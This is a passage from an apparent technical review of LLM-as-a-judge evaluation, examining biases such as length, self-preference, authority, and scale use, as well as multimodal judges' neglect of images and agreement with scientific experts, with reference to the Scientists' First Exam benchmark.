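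Most of the discrepancy arises because the two figures cover different comparisons. The raw figure leaves out every pair that the human rater called a tie, while the low kappa makes sense only if it includes them. Ties are hard to agree on, so leaving them out raises the judge's measured agreement. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4's agreement with experts was 85% without ties and 66% with them.

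GPT-4o's kappa of 0.451 corresponds to a raw agreement with ties of 0.333 + 0.667 × 0.451 = 63%, close to that 66%. Of the 38-point gap, about 20 points therefore come from leaving out ties in only one figure, and about 18 come from the correction for chance. The split is roughly even for the other judges too.

RewardBench and JudgeBench support this reading. Their labels have no ties, and when two labels are equally common, the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the judge's error rate. GPT-4o's error rates were 11.7% on RewardBench and 33.3% on JudgeBench, close to the reported gaps of 13.8 and 35.8 points.

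Norman and colleagues are right to recommend kappa. On MT-Bench, an advertised agreement of 85% tends to correspond to a kappa of about 0.48. However, subtracting 38 points from agreement figures on other tests is not a reliable way to estimate kappa. For example, if a judge of scientific answers agrees with experts on 85% of a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its kappa is about 0.70.

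### Length

A judge has a length bias if padding improves the grade. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

Norman and colleagues measured length bias differently, as the correlation between the difference in length of the two answers and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length is now a minor concern in ordinary pairwise grading, but warn against extending this to other prompts and tasks.

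These correlations look too small. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluations, found that human experts and GPT-4 both chose the longer answer on MT-Bench much more often than the shorter one. The stronger models in that test wrote longer answers. A judge that agrees with the experts on more than 80% of the pairs without ties should therefore also choose the longer answer more often, even if it has no length bias.

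The values are also smaller than chance would usually produce. If the test covered all 2,391 comparisons in both orders, a judge that chose at random would exceed 0.011 about half the time, but none of the 21 did. One possible cause is an error that makes the two orders cancel out, such as swapping the answers without swapping their lengths. The researchers plan to release the individual verdicts, which would make this easy to check.

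Longer answers can have real advantages, so even a correct correlation between length and score would not isolate length bias. Padding experiments are better evidence. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) padded the wrong answers in RewardBench to about twice their length. The error rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a small judge, rose from 24.9% to 58.5%, and that of Mistral-7B rose from 34.7% to 65.7%. Cutting the padded answers back to about their original length lowered the rates to 24.6% and 29.9%.

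Truncating answers is a poor remedy in science because the conclusion often comes last. A stronger judge helped a lot in the 2023 test. For short answers, a program can also extract the final value and show the judge only that.

### Preference for the judge's own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers or those of related models. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human raters gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. However, both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to establish the bias.

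*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge's high grade for its own answer does not by itself show bias, because the answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's grades for its own answers with "gold" judgments of the same answers and counts only the difference as bias.

Some LLM judges overrate their own answers, while others underrate them. *UDA* (2025), which proposes a way to correct pairwise judges, reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% relative to other judges on one benchmark.

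Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that grade one answer at a time against separate criteria, which is closer to SFE's method. They looked only at criteria that an answer fails, and counted how often the judge wrongly marks them as met. If $O(J,G)$ is that error rate when judge $J$ grades model $G$, the self-preference ratio is

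$$\frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The family ratio has the same denominator, but its numerator is the error rate for other models from the same family. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, running the code against tests shows whether it meets each criterion. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the majority vote of five judges served as the ground truth.

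| Judge | LiveCodeBench, own | LiveCodeBench, family | HealthBench, own | HealthBench, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Although GPT-5's ratio was 20, the bias affected few of its verdicts on LiveCodeBench, because 97% of them were correct. Part of the ratio reflects GPT-5's ability, since models that program well make subtler mistakes. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups and 0 in the easiest.

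On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the panel did, after an adjustment for its general strictness. It scored GPT-oss-120B, a model from the same family, 1.5 points lower than the panel did, even though the family ratio was 1.37. The two measures can disagree because the ratio counts only criteria that the judge wrongly marks as met, while the score also depends on those it wrongly marks as missed.

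Self-preference seems to depend partly on whether a judge recognizes its own output. On LiveCodeBench, the open models had an average ratio of 1.88 for outputs they identified as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. Self-preference was much worse in pairwise grading than when the judge graded each answer separately.

The best-tested remedy is a committee of judges. A majority vote of five judges from different companies reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18. For IFEval, a test of following instructions, the ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but that change was well within the margin of error. A committee can't remove the bias completely, partly because judges share some errors. Having judges reason more before their verdict didn't help.

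### Cited authority and confident tone

An LLM judge might give a wrong answer a better grade if the answer cites a textbook or sounds certain. A researcher could test this by adding "as standard stellar catalogues confirm" to an answer that gives a star's temperature as 7,000 K when the reference is 5,402 K, then checking whether the grade rises.

There is much less evidence about how an answer's tone biases judges than about the other biases. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a study of prompts for LLM applications, states that judges reward a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong, but doesn't measure the effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an answer's sentiment can influence the verdict. Lai and colleagues list authority bias among the biases they found in Qwen2.5-7B, but don't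 report a separate error rate for it.

A related, better-measured problem is that a judge can accept faulty reasoning in the answers it grades. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 wrong answers to ten maths questions, presenting the answers to each question in two orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve at least some of the problems when asked directly. Failures fell to 6 when it solved each problem before grading in the same prompt, and to 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem in a separate prompt and then supplied that solution as a reference.

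A reference answer is therefore probably the best available protection against a judge scoring a persuasive wrong answer too highly. It works less well for claims the reference doesn't cover, such as the k-point in SFE's band-gap task.

### Uneven use of the number scale

A numerical grade can also depend on how the prompt presents the scale. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five judges grade the same answers from 1 to 5 and changed only the grading prompt. These are the results for GPT-4o on 2,780 answers:

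| Change to the prompt | Grades that changed | Average change, all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score descriptions run from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.29 |
| Score descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 0.27 |
| Letters instead of numbers | 18.2% | 0.21 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.19 |
| A reference answer labelled "5" | 45.5% | 0.56 |

An ideal judge would ignore the first four changes, because they don't affect the quality of an answer. Some of the changed grades may be ordinary variation between runs, which occurs even at a temperature of 0. In the last row, the reference answer gives the judge new information, so some of the changes may be corrections. GPT-4o was among the more stable judges, whereas reversing the order changed 46% of the grades from the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

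*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) compares a list of score descriptions to a multiple-choice question to explain why their order affects scores. Judges tend to pick options at particular positions in the list. Averaging over a few random orders reduced the resulting error for most models, but it improved agreement with human graders mainly for judges with a strong position bias.

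SFE's prompt describes only the two ends of its scale, so it has no list of descriptions to reorder, but the judge has to decide how to use the numbers in between, and this can skew the scores. Suppose every answer from model A is half right, while model B gets half its answers fully right and the rest fully wrong. Both should score 50 out of 100. If GPT-4o gives 9 for a right answer, as it appears to do, 3 for a half-right one and 0 for a wrong one, A scores 30 and B scores 45.

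Publishing the distribution of grades would show whether a judge avoids some numbers. An itemised rubric with fixed points would mostly prevent the problem.

### Searching for unlisted biases

All of these studies start from a bias that someone already suspected. BiasScope, the system that Lai and colleagues built, searches for new ones automatically. It starts with a list of seven known biases and repeats these steps up to four times:

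1. A "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers so that they appeal to one of the biases on the list, while keeping them wrong.
2. The judge compares each rewritten answer with a correct one and explains its verdict.
3. Where the judge picks the wrong answer, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to expose more of what influenced it.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases behind them and merges duplicates.
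5. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench to appeal to each new bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

The system found between 14 (Qwen3-8B) and 48 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) biases in each of seven small judges. These biases include a preference for novel information and an "exact match" bias, which favours answers that repeat the wording of the source or reference over equally correct ones. The exact match bias would matter for SFE because a judge with it would make some of the same mistakes as BERTScore.

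The bias counts are probably too high, because a bias passes step 5 if it raises the error rate at all. For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" passed when the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three of the 620 pairs. Several of the model's other biases also overlap, such as "elaboration bias", "explanation bias" and "information bias".

Length may explain more of the results than Lai and colleagues suggest. On RewardBench, changing the wrong answers to appeal to various biases raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but also made those answers about a third longer. Cutting them to slightly less than their original length lowered the error rate to 27.9%, which eliminated 86% of the increase. For Mistral-7B, the figure was 93%. The researchers take the 3 points that remained for Llama as evidence that length isn't the main cause. But the cuts may have removed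 the appealing passages as well as the extra length, so the test doesn't show whether length was the main cause.

Lai and colleagues also used the system to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on JudgeBench to 74.7% on JudgeBench-Pro. Doubao-Seed-1.6 had an error rate of 20.4% on the harder benchmark. The researchers kept only examples that another judge, Qwen3-32B, had judged wrongly in both answer orders, so these rates don't measure how often judges fail in ordinary use. The results do show that biases found in a small model can also cause errors in much larger ones.

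Retraining on such examples slightly lowered the judges' error rates on RewardBench, from 14.3% to 13.3% for Mistral-7B and from 21.5% to 20.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on the same data without the rewritten answers made both judges worse.

### Biases that matter for scientific answers

Most of this evidence comes from judges that compared pairs of chatbot answers without a reference answer. SFE's judge grades one scientific answer at a time and has the reference answer, which changes how much each bias is likely to matter.

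| Bias | Likely importance in SFE | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Position | None | The judge sees only one model's answer |
| Length | Low for numbers, moderate for paragraphs | The reference fixes the content, but the judge decides how to treat additions |
| Self-preference | Low for numbers, moderate for paragraphs | A bare number has no recognisable style |
| Authority and tone | Low where the reference covers the claim, otherwise unknown | The judge can't check extra claims against the image |
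| Scale use | High wherever there is partial credit | The prompt doesn't define the grades between 0 and 10 |

Longer answers could also get lower grades in SFE, because they have more room for incorrect additions, which lose points. One could test the effect of length by adding the same true but irrelevant paragraph to a sample of right and wrong answers and having GPT-4o grade them again.

### GPT-4o as a judge of GPT models

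*Scientists' First Exam* uses GPT-4o to judge 16 models, four of which are from OpenAI, including GPT-4o itself. The other three are in the top four. GPT-4o ranks eighth, but this doesn't rule out favouritism, since a neutral judge might have put it lower.

If GPT-4o favoured OpenAI's models, their lead should be largest where the judge has the most discretion. These are the average English scores by type of question, without Gemini-2.5-Pro, which mostly ran out of tokens:

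| Type of question | Four OpenAI models | Eleven other models | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Exact match" | 22.2 | 19.2 | 16% |
| Multiple choice | 39.7 | 33.5 | 18% |
| Open | 44.2 | 33.5 | 32% |

The pattern fits favouritism, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows it too. Its lead over the other ten non-OpenAI models is 13% on "exact match" questions, 28% on multiple choice and 43% on open questions. Strong models may simply have a larger advantage when they have to write an explanation. GPT-4o's own lead on open questions is only 10%, although a judge biased towards its own style should favour itself most.

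BERTScore can't show whether an LLM judge's scores reflect favouritism, because the two scores often differ for other reasons. A second metric can rule out favouritism only if it measures correctness well and has no such bias.

A much better test would be to have experts, or a committee of judges from other companies, grade the same saved answers. The estimate of favouritism would then be

$$(\text{GPT-4o's grade} - \text{second grade})_{\text{OpenAI models}} - (\text{GPT-4o's grade} - \text{second grade})_{\text{other models}}$$

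For example, if GPT-4o gives OpenAI's models an average of 44 and experts give them 40, while GPT-4o gives the other models 34 and experts give them 33, the estimated favouritism is 4 − 1 = 3 points. Subtracting the second difference removes GPT-4o's general leniency. Experts would be a safer baseline than other LLM judges, which may share GPT-4o's biases. Some of the other models may also have been trained on text that GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o could then score them too highly as well, which would make the estimate too low.

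Another test would be to have GPT-4o rephrase Claude's answers and have an expert confirm that the content is the same. If GPT-4o then graded the rephrased answers higher than the originals, style would be the only plausible reason.

Favouritism on the open questions alone is very unlikely to explain why o3 came first. The published averages imply that only 104 of the 817 judged questions were counted as open in the results, although the dataset labels 126 as open. To put o3 ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o would have had to inflate o3's grades on those questions by 19 points out of 100, about four times the bonus GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench. Second place is less certain, because a bonus of 4.5 points on the open questions would be enough to explain o1's lead over Claude.

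## Judges that are shown the image

*Scientists' First Exam* doesn't give its judge the images. The judge can score an answer without them when the reference states the only right answer, such as a temperature.

A judge needs the image when there is no reference, for example when researchers collect answers to new questions that no expert has worked through. It also needs the image when many different descriptions are right. Two astronomers describing the same spectrum might mention different lines, so one's description would be a poor answer key for the other's. A reference can also omit something the model identified correctly, such as the k-point in SFE's band-gap task.

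A judge that is shown the image can misread it and add its own errors to the grade. GPT-4o, for example, is bad at estimating a star's temperature from a spectrum, so it would probably reject many right answers if it graded other models' estimates by reading the plot itself. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, withholds the image from its judge by default for this reason. Irrelevant images can also do harm. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), a test of 13 multimodal models as annotators, found that such images made the models' labels less stable without adding useful information.

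Whether checking answers against the image helps depends on how often the judge reads the image correctly and how often the answers are wrong. If 90% of the details that models add to their answers are true, a judge that accepts every detail is right 90% of the time, and one that checks each detail but is right only 80% of the time makes twice as many mistakes. If only half the details are true, the judge that accepts everything is right 50% of the time, while the one that checks is still right 80% of the time.

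### Two descriptions of a spectrum

Suppose a plot shows the spectrum of a glowing gas cloud. The tallest peak is at 656 nm, where hydrogen emits red light, and there are smaller peaks at 486, 496 and 501 nm.

One model's description is "The strongest peak is at 656 nm, from hydrogen." Another model's is "The spectrum has several narrow emission lines. The strongest is at 501 nm, from doubly ionised oxygen, with a weaker oxygen line at 496 nm and a hydrogen line at 486 nm. A very hot star must be lighting the cloud." The second description is wrong about which peak is strongest, and its conclusion about the star depends on that error, but its other details are right.

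| What there is to check | Judge with only the question and answers | Judge with the image | Judge with the reference "656 nm, hydrogen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen emits at 656 nm | Yes, from general knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| 501 nm isn't the strongest peak | No | Yes, if it compares the heights correctly | Yes |
| There are peaks at 486 and 496 nm | No | Yes, if it can make them out | No |

Without the image or a reference, both descriptions are plausible, because all four wavelengths belong to common lines in such clouds. The judge might well prefer the second for its detail. A judge with the image can find the error only if the plot is clear enough. In a coarse plot, for instance, nitrogen's line at 658 nm merges with the hydrogen line.

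It is probably best to give the judge both the image and the reference, and to tell it to follow the reference wherever it covers a claim and use the image for everything else. If the two conflict, the judge should flag the question for an expert. This might have revealed SFE's impossible grain size of 0.1 nm.

### The first tests, in 2024

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for judges that see images. It uses 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction from 14 datasets, including charts, mathematical diagrams and science questions. Six models responded to these, and six of the paper's authors then scored the answers from 1 to 5, chose the better of two, and ranked several at once.

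GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images, agreed best with the human graders. It chose the same answer as they did in 77% of pairs when ties were excluded. Its scores matched theirs less closely, with a mean correlation of 0.49. The correlation was 0.65 for charts but 0.38 for science questions. Gemini's mean correlation was 0.30, mainly because it gave most answers a score of about 4.

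The researchers also tested GPT-4V on a smaller sample without the images:

| What GPT-4V received | Correlation with human scores | Agreement on pairs without ties |
|---|---|---|
| The image (full set) | 0.490 | 77.3% |
| A detailed written description | 0.435 | 87.8% |
| No visual information | 0.299 | 86.8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that visual information helps judging, and it clearly helped GPT-4V with scoring. When comparing pairs of answers, however, GPT-4V did almost as well with no visual information as with a description, which suggests that the wording of the answers was often enough to predict which one people preferred. The first row covers different examples, so it is only roughly comparable. Three text-only judges agreed less with the human scores when they had the description.

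The paper also gives evidence against relying on a judge's own reading. When GPT-4V had to work through the image and the question in extra steps before grading, its correlation with the human scores fell from 0.557 to 0.299 on ten of the datasets. The researchers suggest that misreadings in the early steps made the final grades less accurate. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the same steps reduced misreadings on a set of hard cases.

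### Grades with the image removed or swapped

A judge that uses the image should lower its grade when the image no longer supports the answer. Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 models for this in *MM-JudgeBias*. Each judge graded an answer from 1 to 10, first with the original material and then after one of nine alterations. The 1,804 samples draw on 29 existing benchmarks.

Five alterations remove or contradict the evidence:

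- a black image replaces the original
- the question is blank
- the image is black and the question is blank
- an unrelated image replaces the original
- an unrelated question replaces the original

If $y$ is the original grade and $\hat y$ the grade after the alteration, the score for these five is the drop as a share of the largest possible drop:

$$\mathrm{BD} = \text{mean of } \frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1}$$

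A drop from 9 to 5 counts as 4/8 = 0.5. Samples with an original grade of 1 don't count, since that grade can't drop.

The other four alterations shouldn't affect the grade. They add a caption to the question, add an unrelated image to a text-only task, change the image's appearance slightly, or print words from the question on it. Here the score measures stability:

$$\mathrm{BC} = \text{mean of } 1-\frac{|y-\hat y|}{\max(y-1,\,10-y)}$$

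A change from 9 to 8 counts as 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. These are some of the results, with the last column averaged over the four harmless alterations:

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 | 0.91 |
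| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.989 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.992 | 0.91 |
| Mean of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 | 0.87 |

Nearly all the judges lowered their grades sharply when the answer didn't fit the question, which was clear from the text alone, but many barely reacted to the wrong image. GPT-5.1's score of 0.296 with an unrelated image means that a grade of 9 would fall to about 6.6. With a black image, GPT-4.1 mini would only lower a 9 to about 8.6. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better, so the problem isn't inherent in multimodal judges. Claude also did better when it reasoned before its verdict. Without reasoning, it scored 0.539 with a black image.

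The paper's overall score averages all nine alterations, which makes weak judges look better than they are. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would score 0 on the five alterations that matter and 1 on the four that don't, for an average of 0.44, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4.1 mini.

Text-only judges also combine high stability with low sensitivity. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims and compared seven judges at similar levels of stability. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim broader or stronger.

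Lee and colleagues repeated the MM-JudgeBias test with three judges that could abstain, to address the objection that a forced grade means little when the image is black and nobody could grade the answer. GPT-5 mini abstained on 17% of samples, Qwen3-VL-8B on 26% and LLaVA-Critic-7B on 7%. When the judges gave a grade, they reacted even less to missing evidence than before. GPT-5 mini's average for the three alterations that remove evidence fell from 0.22 to 0.15.

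*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) raises another objection to tests that alter images. A judge that can't detect an alteration will seem to ignore the image, although the real problem is its poor visual perception. This objection would matter for a small alteration, such as moving one peak of a spectrum by a few nanometres, but it can't explain why a judge would overlook a completely black image.

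A better prompt is an easy but partial remedy. Lee and colleagues told the judges to split the task into criteria and inspect the question, image and answer separately. The overall score rose from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini, but hardly changed for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

### Preference for the more informative answer

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge that neglects the image often bases its choice on how informative an answer looks. An answer looks more informative when it adds more explanations, facts and examples to a minimal reply.

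In one of their examples, the question asks for the name of a park, which the photograph doesn't show. One answer says so, while the other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge prefers the invented name. When the researchers ask the same model the question directly, it correctly replies that the image doesn't show the name.

They first measured how much the image helps judges choose the answer that people preferred. On pairs from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o was right 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, a harder set, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%. None of the six judges gained more than about four percentage points from the image on either set.

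They then had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time, well below chance, when they preferred the less informative one.

This is hard to see from the overall accuracy of 66.5% because the more informative answer was the better one in 68% of the pairs. Always picking the more informative answer would therefore have scored slightly higher than GPT-4o. If the more informative answer were better in only half the pairs, GPT-4o would score about 56%.

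Length explains only part of the bias. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the gap between GPT-4o's two accuracies shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points. The prompt may also contribute, since it lists depth and level of detail among the criteria. But the human annotators had the same criteria and still gave more weight to whether an answer was true.

The researchers propose a remedy called BIRCH, in which the judge writes its own reference from the answers it has to compare:

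1. It checks each answer against the image, correcting errors and removing claims that the image doesn't support.
2. It merges the corrected answers into a single text, the "anchor".
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

For the gas cloud, the anchor should give 656 nm as the strongest peak and keep the weaker lines that only the second description mentions. The judge would then penalize the second description for its wrong peak but not for its correct details.

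| GPT-4o's method | All pairs | More informative answer is better | Less informative answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Its own answer as the reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

The middle row shows why the anchor includes material from both answers. When GPT-4o compared the two answers with one it had written independently, it rejected correct details that its own answer left out. A brief expert reference could cause the same problem.

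BIRCH improved all eight judges tested, by between 2.6 and 9.8 points, but roughly doubled the time per verdict for the one model the researchers timed. It doesn't remove the bias, since GPT-4o still did worse than chance when the less informative answer was better. If the judge overlooks the wrong peak in the first step, the anchor will contain that error too.

Newer models may be harder to mislead. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), the three strongest judges, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost at most 4.2 percentage points when explanations were added to the candidate answers. Open-source judges lost an average of 20.3 points.

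### Perceptual judgment bias

A judge that accepts the peak at 501 nm may have misread the plot, or it may be able to read the plot but not use that information when grading. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge via Perceptual Perturbation*. They kept the images unchanged and altered a visual fact in the answers, such as a colour or the number of objects, while keeping the reasoning plausible. The judge had to prefer the original answer. Whenever it failed, they checked whether it could answer the underlying visual question directly.

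| Judge | Right | Wrong, and misread the image | Wrong, but read the image correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after their training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

In more than half of their errors, the untrained judges had therefore answered the visual question correctly. Better vision alone wouldn't fix these errors. The true share of such errors is probably somewhat lower, because a judge can answer a visual question correctly by luck.

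To train judges, Park and colleagues built about 3,000 sets of three answers to the same question: a correct one, one with a false visual fact, and one with both a false visual fact and faulty reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out verdicts and a program rewards the better ones. A judge received a reward of 1 for ranking the three answers in that order, 2/3 or 1/3 for a partly correct order, and 0 for the reverse order.

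The training clearly helped with false visual facts, although the test used the same kind of alteration as the training data. It had much less effect on overall agreement with people. With 10,000 training examples per version, Flex-Judge's accuracy on pairs without ties rose from 62.3% before training to 64.1% after training on ordinary preference data and 64.8% after training on the altered answers. Ordinary preference data was therefore enough to produce most of this small gain.

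The abstract of a workshop version of the paper reports the largest gains on mathematical and scientific tasks. The main paper's results are more mixed. On pairs of answers to science questions, a Qwen3-VL judge's accuracy rose from 60.6% to 66.3%, but Flex-Judge's rose only from 66.0% to 66.5%.

### Agreement with human annotators

Some comparisons with people are much more favourable. Shih, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, had Gemini 3 Pro and three human annotators grade the answers of three models from 0 to 5. The test had 280 questions, 50 of them about images, including 15 on charts and 15 on mathematical figures. The judge received both the image and the reference answer. These are the average grades for the image questions:

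| Model | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.46 | 3.82 | 3.98 | 3.94 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 2.52 | 3.28 | 2.28 | 2.32 |
| Phi-4 | 2.20 | 2.66 | 1.80 | 2.24 |

All four graders ranked the models in the same order, and the judge's average for each model falls within the range of the annotators' averages. For Qwen-2.5, the annotators' averages differ from each other by one point, more than the judge's average differs from any of them.

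These figures are encouraging for comparing models, but they don't show whether the judge agreed with the annotators on any particular answer. If an annotator gave half the answers a 5 and the other half a 0, and the judge did the reverse, both would have an average of 2.5 and the same distribution of grades. Shih and colleagues report only averages and overall distributions.

The averages also suggest that the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, may favour models from its own family. The paper describes the judge as slightly stricter than the annotators, but the judge graded Gemini 2.5 above the annotators' average for text, audio, video and images. On the image questions, its grades were 0.19 points higher than the annotators' for Gemini 2.5 and an average of 0.18 points lower for the other two models, a gap of 0.36 points when calculated before rounding. The judge might favour a related model, or it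 might use more of the scale, giving higher grades to good answers and lower grades to bad ones. Grades for individual answers would help distinguish these explanations.

A high correlation between rankings can be weak evidence when few models are ranked. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), a study of scientific figures, compared GPT-4o's grades with human ones on 120 descriptions. The two resulting rankings of models had a rank correlation of 0.80, but with only four models, that means two adjacent ones were in swapped order. GPT-4o's scores were also consistently offset from the human ones, and GPT-4o and the human graders often disagreed about which types of error a description contained.

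*DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that produce data visualisations, reports agreement separately for rubric items, whole tasks and models. On 210 tasks, the weighted kappa for single items was 0.82 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and the human graders, and 0.90 among the humans. Agreement on single items is much stronger evidence than matching averages, and it suggests that a judge can check individual chart features well when a detailed rubric specifies them.

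A judge's agreement with experts also depends on which feature it checks. In *From Pixel to Coding* (2026), models wrote code to reproduce scientific figures, and multimodal judges compared the results with the originals. Twelve experts rated 1,000 of the same pairs of figures. The judges agreed with the experts more closely about the type of chart and its text than about the data, which usually matters most in a scientific figure.

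## How far LLM judges agree with scientific experts

A benchmark that relies on an LLM judge assumes that a scientist would have given roughly the same marks. The case for using a judge in science depends on four claims:

1. Scientists who mark the same answers mostly agree with each other.
2. The judge mostly agrees with the scientists.
3. It agrees for the right reasons, so that it lowers a grade because the science is wrong and not because the answer is short or plainly worded.
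4. The agreement carries over to models and fields that nobody has checked.

*Scientists' First Exam* doesn't test these claims for GPT-4o, so the evidence has to come from other benchmarks.

### Agreement among experts

Four PhD candidates marked 160 answers for Zhao and colleagues, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.695. Models answer roughly half of the benchmark's questions correctly, so two candidates probably gave the same mark to about 85% of the answers.

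That puts a ceiling on any judge. Suppose each candidate marks a share $a$ of the answers correctly and their mistakes are independent. Two candidates agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.85$$

This gives $a$ = 0.92, so a judge that never made a mistake would agree with any one candidate on only 92% of the answers.

Expert mistakes also distort the average score on a hard benchmark. If 20% of a model's answers are right, an expert who misjudges 8% of both right and wrong answers accepts 0.20 × 0.92 + 0.80 × 0.08 ≈ 25% of them. A majority vote of three such experts would accept about 21%.

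Experts also disagree with answer keys. Zhao and colleagues had three PhD students answer 300 specialised multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4o had written from research papers. The students' answers matched the key 87% of the time on average, compared with 53% for the best of three models. The 13% that didn't match includes the students' mistakes and probably some errors in the key.

Agreement depends heavily on what the experts have to decide. For *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues had three people compare two versions of a scientific sentence and say which, if either, claimed more than the evidence supports. Overall, two annotators agreed on 85% of the pairs. They agreed on every pair that differed only in formatting, but on 40% of those where one version added a phrase explaining a term. One annotator consistently took the extra precision as a change in the claim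 and the other two almost never did, so no judge could have agreed with all three on those pairs.

### Agreement between judges and experts

In an early test, *GPT-4 as an Effective Zero-Shot Evaluator for Scientific Figure Captions* (2023) compared GPT-4's ratings of 3,600 captions for 600 figures with those of PhD students. GPT-4 also received the paragraphs that mention each figure. Kendall's correlation was 0.401, so GPT-4 put about 70% of pairs of captions in the same order as the students, ignoring ties. Computing undergraduates agreed less with the PhD students than GPT-4 did. The paper leaves the factual accuracy of captions to future work, so the result gives little evidence of whether GPT-4 would notice a wrong number.

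*SCIEval*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, is a metric for such errors. It checks a text's relevance and accuracy against the scientific image itself. Its training data included captions altered to contain a small mistake, such as a different colour, position or number. On a sample of 200 captions and generated images, its relevance scores were closer to human ratings than GPT-4o's were. But the three human raters sometimes differed by two points on a five-point scale, so no metric could have matched all of them.

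Medicine has more evidence from practising experts. GREEN (Ostmeier and colleagues, 2024) is a language model trained to compare a radiology report with a radiologist's report and list the errors. Its score is the number of matching findings divided by the total number of matching findings and clinically significant errors. This score followed radiologists' error counts more closely than BERTScore did. For HealthBench, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with doctors who had graded the same answers. In five of seven themes, GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors' grades more closely than the average doctor did.

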